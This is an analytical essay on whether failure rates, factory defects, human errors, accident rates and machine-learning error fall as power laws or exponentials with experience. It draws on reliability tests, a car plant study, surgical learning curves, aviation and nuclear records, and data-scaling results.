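In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, the NASA engineer Harry Jones argues that machines under test usually fail often for a short period, then at a constant lower rate for a long one. He collected 14 records of failure times, nearly all from military handbooks. Four showed no growth in reliability, and nine of the other ten fitted this pattern. The period of improvement covered only about six failures on average, and in most of the records it was over by the halfway point of the test.

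Jones calls the early decline "exponential", although he fits power laws to it. An exponential decline would remove the same percentage every hour, rather than every time the hours double as a power law does. Jones subtracts an estimate of the final constant rate from the average failure rate at each point and fits a power law to the remainder. His argument depends on the slope of that fit. If it is close to 1, the remainder is falling as 1/T, as it would after an early burst of failures had ended. In the nine records, the slope was between 0.93 and 1.18.

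That slope depends heavily on how much Jones subtracts. He shows this with the first five failures of a 56-failure record that Crow used. Subtracting nothing gives a slope of 0.55, and subtracting 0.22 failures per hour gives 1.23. He settles on 0.1965 because it brings the slope to almost 1 (0.998). Subtracting 0.135, the rate he takes from the full record, gives 0.76 for the same five failures.

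Subtracting the final average also makes the slope of a true power law steeper. If 20 failures followed Duane's formula exactly with b = 0.4, applying Jones's procedure to the first 15 would give a slope of about 0.74. A slope near 1 is still evidence of an early burst, but weaker evidence than it seems.

His test for whether growth occurred is weaker. He compares the final average failure rate with an initial rate, which is one divided by the time of the first failure. A machine with a constant failure rate would appear to improve about 63% of the time, because that is how often the first failure comes sooner than the average interval. About nine of 14 such machines would pass by luck, and ten of Jones's 14 records passed. But luck is not a good explanation for the largest declines. In five records the final rate was less than a tenth of the initial one, and we would expect only one or two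 such records if failure rates were constant.

The four records without growth may also be weak evidence about test-and-fix programmes. Ten of the 14 records, including these four, come from a handbook of test methods from the American military publisher NPFC (1996). The handbook covers tests for deciding whether to accept equipment as well as tests for improving it. As Jones acknowledges, nobody should expect growth from a test that only measures the failure rate.

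The 56-failure record supports his view without any subtraction. Six failures came in the first 25 hours, a rate of 0.24 per hour. The next four came at 0.13 per hour, as did the 40 after those. If this machine improved, it did so almost entirely in its first day or two. But the record comes from the Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), in a chapter on projecting reliability beyond what a test has demonstrated. Engineers use such projections to account for fixes they make after testing. If they held fixes back until after this test, the failure rate would have stayed level during it, whatever they had learned.

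Jones's pattern has an older relative with a floor built into it. In a model from IBM, dating from 1965, random failures occur at a constant rate that testing can't reduce. The machine also starts with a fixed number of defects, and testing removes them at a pace proportional to the number left. The failure rate is then

current failure rate = floor + A × e^(−cT)

where A is the removable part of the rate at the start and c sets how quickly it disappears. This is a true exponential, and it levels off much sooner than a power law does.

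Oates and colleagues preferred the IBM model for forecasting because engineers can estimate its terms from what they know about the equipment. But they had fitted it to only two of their records and said it needed more validation. Their other data make a floor on the failure rate plausible. On average, manufacturers could identify a fix for only about half of the failures, so the rest would have remained even if every fix had worked. Equipment that was already mature showed little or no reliability growth.

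The power law may still hold for machines that engineers keep fixing. An earlier Hughes Aircraft study, summarised by Oates and colleagues, fitted six formulas to many records. Duane's formula almost always fitted but was seldom the best, while IBM's was best for airborne equipment. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems reports that reliability often keeps growing for several thousand hours before levelling off, if it levels off at all. The averaging may account for some of this persistence, since the manual also notes that the plot is insensitive to changes late in a test.

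### Steps, conditions and forecasts

The National Research Council points out that Duane's power law has reliability rising continuously, even while a test is running and nobody is changing the design. In practice, reliability improves in steps, when engineers install fixes. Crow's model treats the smooth curve as an approximation to these steps, which is reasonable when there are many small fixes at short intervals. The approximation works badly when engineers save up their fixes and install them together, because the measured mean time between failures then lags behind the plan for a while and jumps.

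The size and timing of the steps also affect the curve's shape. Jaaskelainen (1982), in *Reliability Growth and Duane Learning Curves*, showed that the Duane plot is curved if the failure rate falls by the same ratio from each test to the next, and reported that exponential models agreed well with practice. If the tests are equally long, a constant ratio means that the failure rate falls exponentially with test hours. If each test lasted twice as long as the one before, the same ratio would give something close to Duane's straight line. A power law in test hours may therefore depend partly on how a programme schedules its tests.

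Reliability growth is specific to the conditions of use. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and fix at low temperatures and then test at high ones. Its measured reliability may fall even though it now has fewer faults, because heat exposes different ones. The same can happen when a realistic field test follows a mild laboratory test. The council mentions, as a somewhat extreme idea, a separate growth curve for each environment.

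The Air Force records suggest how large the effect can be. Some of the tests concentrated on the harshest parts of a mission and cut out most of the easy running. Failures for which manufacturers had no fix occurred about 6.5 times as often as a standard handbook predicted for normal service. Oates and colleagues attributed the gap to the severity of the tests, which would make an hour of such testing equivalent to several hours of ordinary flying, but part of it could be error in the handbook's predictions. Cumulative hours are hard to interpret without a description of what the machine was doing.

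The council therefore accepts some uses of the models but not others. It considers them reasonable for deciding how much testing to budget when engineers know little about the new system and can use a slope from similar systems. It also accepts them for tracking reliability during development if someone checks the assumptions, but doubts that they do this better than ordinary regression. It does not support using them to forecast reliability without comprehensive validation, which it expects would regularly show that they cannot predict "past the very near future".

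A small error in the slope can change the required test time by weeks. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems gives the example of a machine that has an average MTBF of 60 hours after 100 hours of testing and needs a current MTBF of 600 hours. Reaching that takes about 9,000 test hours if the slope is 0.40 and 7,600 if it is 0.41, a difference of eight weeks of continuous running. Yet NIST's ten failures were not enough to show whether the slope was nearer 0.3 or 0.6.

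## Do factory defects and product faults fall with output, or with time?

A car plant can log a million defects in a few months, which makes a trend much easier to see than in prototype tests, where engineers often have only ten or twenty failures to judge from. In one plant that economists followed for a year, defects per car fell almost exactly as a power of cumulative output. It is harder to show that output caused the fall, because time was passing too, and evidence on how cars hold up after sale points to time instead.

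### One plant, one year

Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied nearly 200,000 cars one assembly plant built in a single production year. The plant's software logged several hundred operations on each car and any problem that arose. The carmaker had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and organised the workers into teams, so the plant was almost starting afresh. Its equipment then stayed the same all year, so new machinery can't explain the fall in defects.

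In mid-August, in the first week with more than 100 cars, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the year about 10. The fitted exponent b is 0.28 in weekly data and 0.30 in daily data, so defects fell by 18% or 19% with each doubling of output. Costs in many industries fall at a similar rate, as do failure rates in formal tests.

Most of the fall in defects came early because most of the doublings in cumulative output came early. Cumulative output grew about a hundredfold in the first eight weeks, which with an exponent of 0.28 implies a drop from 70 defects to about 19. It grew perhaps another 20-fold over the rest of the year, which would bring defects down to about 8.

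The curve accounts for 96% of the variation in the weekly data (on logarithmic scales) and 94% in the daily data. Each point averages only that week's or day's cars, so the fit avoids the running averages that can make Duane's plot misleading.

Levitt and colleagues could check whether defects had really fallen or workers had just reported fewer of them as the year went on, because inspectors examined 15 to 20 finished cars a day and scored every fault by severity. The audit scores also fell by about 70% in the first eight to ten weeks, and the most serious faults declined fastest, so the cars leaving the factory had improved.

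Defects also fell by about the same percentage at good, middling and bad work stations. The worst fifth of the stations produced more than 80% of the defects, and nearly all of the early drop in the number of defects came from stations like these.

### Why output and time are hard to separate

Suppose a factory's cumulative output doubles every year and its defect rate falls by 19% with each doubling. The defect rate then also falls by 19% every year. An analyst who ignored output and plotted defects against the calendar would get an equally good fit and the same forecast. In symbols, if cumulative output is n = n₀ × e^(gt), where t is time and g the growth rate, then

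n^−b = n₀^−b × e^(−bgt)

so a power law in output is also an exponential decline in time. Nagy and colleagues ran into the same overlap with costs.

If a factory builds the same number of units every week, its cumulative output is proportional to the number of weeks since it started. A power law in output is then also a power law in weeks, so we can't tell from its data whether defects fall with output or with time.

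Levitt and colleagues tested for a time effect by adding a steady weekly percentage change to their formula. They found that defects rose by about 0.7% a week once output was taken into account, and the exponent on output grew from 0.28 to 0.33. If time rather than output had driven the fall in defects, the weekly change should have been negative and the exponent should have shrunk. This is good evidence against defects falling exponentially with time.

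The plant's figures are weaker evidence against a power law in time. Eight weeks after the start, a power curve that falls from 70 defects in week 1 to 10 in week 47 would be at about 23, and the plant's actual figure was about 20. With numbers this round, it is hard to tell whether defects fell with output or with time. The rapid build-up of production in the first weeks helps separate the two, but for much of the year output and elapsed time rose together.

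Output and time make different predictions when production changes pace, stops, or differs between similar products:

| Situation | If output matters | If time matters |
|---|---|---|
| A plant doubles its weekly production | Defects fall faster per week | Defects fall at the same pace per week |
| A line stops for three months | Defects resume at the old level, or higher if people forget | Defects resume at a lower level |
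| Two models launch together and one sells ten times as many | The bestseller soon has about half the defects (at b = 0.3) | Both have the same defect rate |

The differences can be small. If one of two identical plants has built cars twice as fast as the other since both opened, it should have only 19% fewer defects on any given date, a difference that a bad batch of parts could easily hide.

### A second shift and two new models

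Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift. Its workers were new to the line and had spent one week watching the first shift. They started with slightly fewer defects per car than the first shift had at that point, and averaged 5% to 10% fewer over the year. If each worker had to learn by building cars, the second shift should have started with about 70 defects per car.

The relevant experience therefore belonged to the plant, and little of it depended on who was working. A curve fitted to the second shift's own output has an exponent of 0.03 in the daily data, which is indistinguishable from zero. Absences had only a small effect. Workers noted problems on a team whiteboard, and managers came round about every two weeks to fix what they could at reasonable cost. In the 2013 *Journal of Political Economy* version of the study, Levitt and colleagues conclude that the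 workers were an important channel for learning but did not themselves retain most of the knowledge.

When the second shift started, seven weeks had already passed and the plant had built thousands of cars. Either the time or the output could explain why the new workers did so well.

The new models are more informative. The plant introduced a second model 17 weeks after the first, and a third 13 weeks after that. All three shared the same basic frame and engine. Defects on the first model had fallen by 85% by the time the second arrived, but the second still started high, though not as high as the first had. It caught up with the first within four weeks. The third never caught up, and over the last 12 weeks of the year it had about 16 defects per car, compared with about 8 for each of the others.

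In the same week, the same plant was building one model with half as many defects as another. Neither the date nor the plant's total output can explain that gap. Some experience carried over, since the second model started with fewer defects than the first had, but much of it was specific to one model. A partial head start flattens the early part of a log-log curve, which may be why the later models had exponents of only about 0.2. The comparison doesn't fully rule out an effect of time, because a model's own output and the weeks since its launch still rose together.

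Introducing new models also temporarily raised defects on the first model, by less than 10% while the second was building up to full production and by almost 30% while the third was. Defects on the second model did not rise. The third model was a specialised version of the first, and Levitt and colleagues suggest that solving the third's problems took resources away from the first.

The redesign at the start of the year was a larger reset. The plant had built the previous design for more than six years, and by the end its defect rates were much lower and had changed only slightly over the final year. We would expect such slow progress under a power law. After five years of steady production, a sixth year raises cumulative output by only a fifth, which at b = 0.3 cuts defects by about 5%.

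### Does experience fade?

The small upward drift in defects, once output was taken into account, could mean that the plant was forgetting. Levitt and colleagues tested this by letting the stock of experience shrink as well as grow:

experience this week = δ × (experience last week + cars built last week)

Here δ is the share of experience that the plant keeps from one week to the next. The estimate is 96.5% from the weekly data and about 93% from the daily data, so the plant loses between 3% and 7% of its experience each week. Without new production, only 3% to 20% of the original experience would remain after 45 weeks.

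With forgetting on that scale, defects would eventually level off at a steady rate of production. Experience stops growing when the weekly loss equals the weekly gain, which happens when the stock reaches δ/(1 − δ) weeks of output, or about 28 weeks at the lower rate of forgetting and 13 at the higher one. Defects would level off at a lower level on a faster line. Cumulative output would keep rising, so it would no longer measure the plant's experience.

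But the evidence for forgetting is weak. The weekly estimate is also consistent with no forgetting, and allowing for it hardly improves the fit. The plant-wide average includes the new models, whose extra defects late in the year would look like lost experience in this calculation. Defects were about 6% higher on Mondays than on the next-worst day, or than the rest of the week would suggest, but Levitt and colleagues think forgetting over the weekend only partly explains this.

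### Light bulbs, motors and solder joints

Records from other factories cover longer periods but have far fewer data points. Compton and colleagues give three examples in which each point is a yearly average. For defects in light bulbs from one General Electric plant over 20 years, an exponential curve in cumulative output has a correlation of 0.82 with the data, and a straight line has 0.86. For the scrap rate of iron castings, the exponential has 0.96 and the straight line 0.94. The two forms differ clearly only for small electric motors, where the straight line has 0.89 and the exponential 0.70.

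The choice of form affects forecasts. Under an exponential, each further 19% cut takes only a fixed number of extra units instead of another doubling of output, and a straight line eventually predicts a negative number of defects. Compton and colleagues related quality only to output, so their examples don't test whether time would have fit the data as well. The companies credited their improvement to constant attention to quality.

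Arthur Schneiderman, an engineer and manager, found that defects fell at a regular rate over time. *Origin of Schneiderman's Half-life Method* describes how, in 1984, he replotted a team's record of soldering defects at Yokogawa Hewlett-Packard. The team had started with faults in 0.4% of solder joints, or about two per circuit board. With defects on a logarithmic scale and time on an ordinary one, the first three years of data fell on a straight line, showing that defects had halved every 3.6 months.

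After more than seven halvings, progress slowed to one halving about every eight months. Schneiderman later learned from the company's managers that most of the remaining causes lay in the design of the boards, which the manufacturing team did not control. The rate of improvement thus depended on who could fix the problem. After five years, only one board in 600 needed rework. Schneiderman puts the total reduction at more than 10,000-fold, but a fall from two defects per board to one in 600 boards is about 1,200-fold.

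An experience curve like the car plant's cannot explain this record. With an exponent of b = 0.3, defects halve when output grows tenfold, so seven halvings would need output to grow ten-million-fold in about two years. Either the exponent was several times larger, or the team's repeated rounds of finding and removing causes mattered more than the number of boards produced. The second explanation seems more likely. But Schneiderman then collected other "exemplary" cases of improvement, so his half-lives describe successful programmes rather than factories in general.

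### Chip yield

Semiconductor makers track yield, which *The learning curve and the yield factor* (Chung, 2001) defines as the share of chips on a wafer (the silicon disc they are made on) that can be sold. According to Kiel University's *Yield Development*, companies may start production with yields as low as 10% to 20%, and yield can later collapse for no obvious reason.

A chip must come through a long series of steps undamaged, like the robot arm's 100-step job. *Yield learning curve models in semiconductor manufacturing* gives each step's yield an exponential learning curve and multiplies the yields together, which likewise produces an S-shaped curve for the whole process. The proposed formulas can include cumulative output, elapsed time and production rate together, so learning in the model need not depend on output alone.

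If a process has many steps that fail independently, raising yield from 15% to 90% requires cutting the error rate per step by a factor of about 18, however many steps there are. At the car plant's learning rate, that would take about 14 doublings of output.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that yields improved because of deliberate work to raise them, not as a by-product of volume. Some knowledge was lost when a process moved from the development site to the factory, but less was lost when the two sites had the same equipment or were close together. New processes also slowed learning on existing ones, because engineers left to debug the new ones. The car plant's first model may have suffered for the same reason when the third was introduced.

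### Faults after the sale

Levin (2000), in *Organizational Learning and the Transfer of Knowledge*, found that the reliability of cars in use, unlike defects on the assembly line, improved mainly with time, and that the number of cars built mattered much less. The study followed car models over their production lives, using reliability measures from the American magazine *Consumer Reports*. Reliability improved along a curve much like the one for production efficiency. Levin attributes the gains to quality work away from the assembly line and to knowledge that reached carmakers from outside.

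Age and cumulative output rise together for any one model, so this result depends on comparing models that sold at different rates. If faults fell with cumulative output with an exponent of 0.3, a model that sold ten times as many cars as another of the same age should have about half the faults. However, carmakers may build a popular model in several plants. Its total output would then overstate each plant's experience, making an effect of output harder to detect.

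Levin also found that in any given year the newest models were the most reliable. Every new model at the car plant started badly, but the bad start was short. The plant built only about 5% of the year's cars in the first eight weeks, so they would barely affect a reliability score for the whole model year. A new design can also remove faults that careful assembly can't fix. Levin concludes that such improvements outweighed both the disruption of a launch and the gradual gains on older models.

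The speed of feedback may explain why output mattered in one study and time in the other. A worker who finds a missing bolt can report it the same day, and each extra car is another chance to find such a problem. But if a seal takes three years to harden, engineers mostly have to wait once a few thousand cars are on the road. They learn little about the seal from building another 100,000 in the meantime.

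On the available evidence, factory defects and later product faults are only loosely related. Levitt and colleagues compared cars built in the same week and found that each extra defect on the line added about 48 cents to the carmaker's warranty costs. At that rate, the fall of about 60 defects per car over the year would save about $29 a car. The researchers could follow claims for at most a year after production, and most cars had no claims in the first nine months. Testing the feedback explanation would require records of line defects and repairs for the same cars over several years, from models with very different sales.

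## Do human errors and accident rates fall as a power law with experience?

At the car plant, most of the learning ended up in the plant's procedures and equipment, not in its workers. A person practising a task alone is a simpler case, and psychologists have studied it for more than a century. Their best-known result is a power law, but it mostly concerns speed, and it fits averages of many people better than individuals. Errors and accidents also tend to fall with experience, both for surgeons and in whole industries, but few of the records are good enough to show which curve the decline follows.

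### The power law of practice

In 1981 the psychologists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments on tasks that ranged from motor skills to problem solving. They averaged the participants in each experiment and found that a power law fitted better than an exponential in all 15. The result became known as the power law of practice:

time per task = floor + A × N^−b

Here N is the number of trials and A is the time that practice can remove. Like cost, time per task has no upper limit.

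In the exponential version, e^(−cN) replaces N^−b, so each trial removes the same share of the time that practice can still save. Under the power law, that share is about b/N, so it shrinks with each trial. If b is 0.3, the tenth trial removes about 3% of what remains and the hundredth about 0.3%.

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that the power law came from averaging across people. They fitted curves to each person's data separately in 17 data sets, and an exponential fit most people better than a power law did. When people learn at different speeds, everyone contributes to the early improvement, but only the slow learners contribute to the later improvement. The average then flattens much as a power law does, even if each person follows an exponential.

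Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, reanalysed the same 17 data sets with a method that penalises formulas for flexibility, and they also allowed for a slow start. An exponential formula performed best in 15 data sets, usually with a delay before fast learning began. A power law with a delay performed best in the other two, both on mental arithmetic, and the ordinary power law performed best in none.

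The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts. For one person learning a motor task, the estimated typical time after unlimited practice was 1.71 seconds with the exponential and 0.11 seconds with the power law. For the first attempt, the estimates were 6.3 and 15.9 seconds, respectively. Evans and colleagues consider both of the power law's figures implausible.

Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 individual curves, each with 500 measurements, and found that several power laws joined end to end fitted better than a single one. People sometimes exhaust one method and start improving again when they find a better one, much as a redesign restarts a product's cost curve. A forecast based only on the first power law would miss this later improvement.

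### Errors in practice experiments

Later writers often extend the law to errors. For example, *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* credits Newell and Rosenbloom with a power law between error rate and practice. But the evidence for speed doesn't necessarily apply to errors. Evans and colleagues used only the times of correct answers, so their results don't show how the share of wrong answers changes.

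Many practice experiments also produce too few errors to fit a curve. In *Integration and segregation of large-scale brain networks during short-term task automatization*, participants received clear instructions and repeated each item eight times. The median error rate fell from 3.1% over the first two repetitions to 1.9% over the last two. A power law through those two figures has an exponent of about 0.30, the same as for defects at the car plant, but other falling curves would fit two points equally well.

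Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. *Writing with the Eyes* followed people learning to type by looking at letters on a screen, with individual error rates from 0% to 41%. An exponential curve fit the decline in errors well. In the young and middle-aged groups, the part of the error rate that practice could remove fell by 63% about every two trials, while the same drop took elderly participants almost six. These are group averages, and averaging people with different learning speeds tends to favour the power law, so the good fit is somewhat stronger evidence for an exponential than usual.

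Errors fell much more slowly in the school music classes described in *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*. Students practising a pitch got it wrong 34.4% of the time on the first attempt, 29.6% on the fifth and 27.3% on the thirtieth. A power law through the first two figures has an exponent of 0.09, but between the fifth and thirtieth attempts the exponent is only half that. Some of the later improvement may not come from learning, because only 11.8% of the practice records reached 30 attempts, and the students who persisted may have been better from the start.

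Larger studies of schoolwork use logistic regression, which assumes that each opportunity to practise multiplies a student's odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Once accuracy is close to 100%, the modelled error rate therefore falls exponentially with practice, not as a power law. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) used this model in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* to analyse more than a million observations from 27 data sets. Students' accuracy after lectures and reading averaged about 65% and varied widely, but they then improved at very similar rates. *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* tested the finding on over 15,000 students of mathematics. Because the model assumes the exponential fall, the similar learning rates are not evidence against a power law.

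A hypothetical example shows how much long-run predictions depend on the assumed curve. A student starts at 65% accuracy, and each opportunity raises her odds of success by 10%. By the tenth opportunity, her error rate is 18.6%. A power law with b = 0.3 and the same start gives 17.5%, a difference a teacher could hardly detect. But the first curve reaches 99% accuracy at about the 43rd opportunity, while the power law reaches it at about the 140,000th.

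### Surgeons and cancer recurrence

Surgery offers records of a bounded outcome over hundreds of repetitions. After a surgeon removes the prostate to treat cancer, the cancer either returns or doesn't. *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve* (Vickers and Cronin, 2010) describes the main data set, which covers 9,076 patients who had open surgery at four American institutions between 1987 and 2003. The main analyses focused on the 7,765 who had received no other cancer therapy before the operation.

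Memorial Sloan Kettering announced in *Outcome of Prostate Cancer Surgery Depends on the Experience of the Surgeon* that patients of highly experienced surgeons were much more likely to be free of cancer five years later. In the study, published in 2007, Vickers and colleagues estimated the five-year risk of recurrence at 17.9% when the surgeon had done 10 earlier operations and 10.7% when the surgeon had done 250. A power law through those two points would have an exponent of 0.16, meaning the risk would fall by about 10% each time the surgeon's experience doubled. But the curve levelled off beyond 250 to 350 operations.

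The levelling off had more to do with how far the patients' cancer had spread than with the surgeons. *Effects of pathologic stage on the learning curve for radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Bianco and colleagues, 2008) separated patients whose cancer was confined to the prostate from those whose cancer had spread locally. For confined cancer, recurrence came close to zero among patients of the most experienced surgeons. For locally advanced cancer, it stopped falling at about 30%, probably because surgery alone can't cure those patients.

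A minimum recurrence rate in one group of patients sets a minimum for all patients combined. If 29% of patients have advanced disease and 30% of those relapse whoever operates, overall recurrence can't fall below about 9%, which is close to where the open-surgery curve flattened. A surgeon who began taking harder cases would appear to get worse even while improving at every kind of operation.

Researchers have since repeated the analysis for two newer techniques. In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts with a camera. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console.

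| Earlier operations by the surgeon | Open | Keyhole | Robotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.9% | 17% | 18.0% |
| 250 | 10.7% | 16% | 17.3% |
| 750 | – | 9% | – |
| 1,000 | – | – | 15.2% |

The keyhole figures come from *The surgical learning curve for laparoscopic compared to open radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Savage and colleagues, 2009), which covers 4,702 patients of 29 surgeons. Recurrence barely changed over the first four or five doublings of experience, then fell by almost half over the next one and a half doublings. Under a power law, the largest absolute gains would come at the start. But the confidence intervals are wide, and leaving out one surgeon who had changed hospitals lowered the middle figure from 16% to 11%.

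Experience with open surgery did not help surgeons doing keyhole surgery. Among surgeons who had done 100 keyhole operations, the recurrence rate was 20.1% for those who had earlier done open surgery and 7.8% for those who had not. Vickers and colleagues suggest that the anatomy looks subtly different to surgeons through the camera and that their old habits mislead them. Counting a surgeon's open and keyhole operations together would have hidden this difference.

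All these curves compare different surgeons at different stages. A weak surgeon who fails to attract patients appears only at the start of the curve, so average results could improve with experience even if nobody learned anything. To check this, Vickers and colleagues looked only at the five keyhole surgeons with at least 250 operations. Recurrence still fell with experience, and by more than in the full group. This is good evidence of learning, but the sample is small, and four of the five surgeons had done open surgery first and so had further to improve.

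The effect of experience is hard to separate from that of calendar time here, as it was in factories. When the researchers added the year of treatment to the keyhole model, the effect of experience was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again once they also accounted for earlier open surgery. The effect is probably real, but its size and shape depend on which other variables the model includes.

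People also differ in how much they learn from repetition. Vickers and Cronin report that surgeons without specialist fellowship training started with results similar to those of trained colleagues but didn't improve. Results also differed among surgeons who had done the same number of operations.

Cancer recurrence after robot-assisted prostate removal falls little as surgeons gain experience. *The Surgical Learning Curve for Biochemical Recurrence After Robot-assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2022) covered 8,101 patients treated by 46 surgeons and found no statistically significant link between experience and recurrence. It gives the difference between 10 and 1,000 operations as 1.6 percentage points, although the rates it reports differ by 2.8 points. Either fall is small for more than six doublings of experience. The study suggests that surgeons now learn from simulators and better training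 what they used to learn by operating on their early patients. If so, beginners at robotic surgery should have better results than beginners at open surgery once had. The table shows no such gap, though the patients may have differed.

### Airlines

A surgeon's curve is based on one person's operations, while an industry's accident rate reflects both the experience of thousands of people and changes in equipment and rules. Commercial aviation has the longest run of improvement. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) used worldwide records to estimate the risk of death each time a passenger boards a flight.

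| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell 39-fold, roughly halving every decade. If total boardings since the start of air travel grew 20-fold between the first period and the last, the exponent would be about 1.2. Even if they grew 50-fold, it would be 0.94. Both exponents are far larger than the car plant's 0.3, and larger than the 0.68 that Lafond and colleagues found for the cost of memory chips.

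Such a high exponent suggests that something besides accumulated flying also lowered the accident rate. Over the same decades, manufacturers built more reliable engines and added cockpit warnings of high ground and other aircraft. Accident investigators published their findings, so an airline could correct faults that had caused fatal accidents only at other airlines. The number of flights an airline has made is therefore a poor measure of its experience.

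The timing also fits a steady yearly percentage fall in risk better than a power law. Total boardings take longer to double now than in the 1970s, when air travel was small and growing fast. If risk followed a power law in total boardings, its yearly percentage fall would therefore have shrunk, but it hasn't.

Recent trends are hard to judge because there are so few crashes. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted one fatal accident in 2023 and seven in 2024, out of roughly 40 million flights a year. That increase could be due to chance. If the true average were four a year throughout, about one year in eleven would have no more than one fatal accident, and about one in nine would have at least seven.

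### Rockets and reactors

Orbital rockets fail often enough to study but fly too seldom to give precise curves. The American space shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice, on its 25th and 113th flights. The formula that NIST recommends for reliability tests gives an exponent of 0.46, which would mean that the failure rate fell by about 27% with each doubling of flights. But the 80% confidence interval runs from 0.71, a 39% fall with each doubling, to −1.09, which would mean that the failure rate more than doubled.

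SpaceX's Falcon 9 seems to have improved much faster. It lost two payloads in fewer than 30 launches, one in flight in 2015 and one on the launch pad in 2016, and then flew more than 300 times before the next loss in 2024. But the company kept redesigning the rocket, so the later flights were not repetitions of the earlier ones.

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, examined successes and failures separately across the world's orbital launch organisations. They found that organisations learned more from failures, and that those lessons lasted longer. The number of launches is therefore a doubtful measure of experience, because as a rocket becomes more reliable, each further hundred launches includes fewer failures to learn from.

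Nuclear power has even fewer serious accidents. In *How Safe Is Nuclear Power?*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), or about one every nine years with 400 reactors. They found little or no learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. With so few core melts, though, they could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

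Counting smaller events gives a clearer trend. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied nuclear events that cost more than $20 million. The rate fell from the 1970s onwards, dropped markedly after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and settled at around 0.003 events per reactor-year. The two largest events, Chernobyl and Fukushima, cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 combined. The accident rate can therefore fall without total harm falling, because one or two events account for most of the harm.

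### Duffey and Saull's minimum

Romney Duffey, a nuclear safety researcher, and John Saull, an aviation safety specialist, proposed a single curve for all such records. In *Know the Risk* (2003) and later work, they argued that people correct mistakes at a pace proportional to how far the accident rate still is above some lowest achievable level. That assumption leads to

accident rate = minimum + (initial rate − minimum) × e^(−kn)

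where n is cumulative experience and k sets the speed of learning. The curve has the same form as IBM's 1965 model of machine failures and the exponential law of practice.

Duffey and Saull supported the formula by putting records from many industries on one graph. They rescaled each record so that experience ran from 0 to 1 and the removable part of the accident rate started at 1, and the points fell near the curve e^(−3x). Part of that agreement comes from the rescaling, which makes every falling record start and end in about the same place. A power law with b = 0.3, rescaled in the same way over a tenfold rise in experience, stays within 0.1 of their curve, which is too close to tell the two apart with scattered accident data. Over a hundredfold rise, the power law falls much faster at first and the difference is clear, but few industries have kept comparable records for that long.

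The airline figures are an awkward test for both formulas. If risk had fallen exponentially with the number of flights, with no minimum, safety would have improved faster and faster, because each decade had more flights than the one before. A suitably chosen minimum could cancel that acceleration, so the record doesn't refute Duffey and Saull, but the risk shows no sign yet of levelling off.

Nuclear events come closer to the predicted pattern, since their rate fell and then settled well above zero. But the sharp drop after 1986 doesn't look like a smooth function of reactor-years. Operators of other reactors could learn from the Chernobyl accident that year without gaining any more operating time of their own.

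## Do the error rates of machine-learning models fall as a power law in data?

A machine-learning model's error on examples it hasn't seen often falls roughly as a power law in the amount of training data, which appears as a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. Researchers can test this by training a model from scratch on 1,000 examples, then on 2,000 and 4,000, and comparing the errors of the three versions. No such experiment is possible for the nuclear industry, because nobody can rerun its history with twice the experience and count the accidents. But the model's error usually falls slowly, and it often measures how well the model predicts, which can be a poor guide to how often it succeeds at a task.

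### Error against examples

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues published an early, broad survey of how error falls as training data grows. They trained leading models for translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech recognition on random subsets of each training set, each subset about twice the size of the one before. At each size they searched for the version of the model that did best on held-out examples, so the models grew along with the data. Error fell as a power law in the amount of data in all four fields.

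| Task | Measure of error | Exponent b | Fall per doubling of data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photo | First guess is wrong | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Same photos | All of the first five guesses are wrong | 0.488 | 29% | 4 times |
| Transcribing speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translating German to English | Wrong word fragments | 0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times |
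| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy loss | 0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000 times |

Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. It is zero if the model always gives that word a probability of 1, and it has no upper limit.

If error falls as a power law in data with exponent b, halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times the data, which is about 10 times at b = 0.3 and about 1,000 times at b = 0.1. Cutting error from 10% to 1% takes about 2,200 times the data at b = 0.3 and ten billion times at b = 0.1. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, for which halving the error takes only four times or twice the data. Hestness and colleagues found that exponents usually fall between 0.07 and 0.35, a range they could not explain.

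The two rows for photos come from the same models and images, but one exponent is more than 1.5 times the other. An exponent therefore depends on how researchers score the answers as well as on how the model learns.

The power law also holds only over a limited range of data. With fewer than about 25 photos of each kind of object, the image models did little better than guessing. At the other end, a model of fixed size eventually stopped improving as data was added. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) levelled off at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. Hestness and colleagues expected mislabelled examples, and cases that nobody could classify with certainty, to set a minimum error rate, but error on the real tasks they tested had not fallen that far.

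Better designs lowered the line without making it steeper. Among models that predicted text one character at a time, a different training algorithm cut the loss by about 5%. Given the slope of those models' line, this was the same improvement as training on about 1.7 times as much data, whatever the size of the training set.

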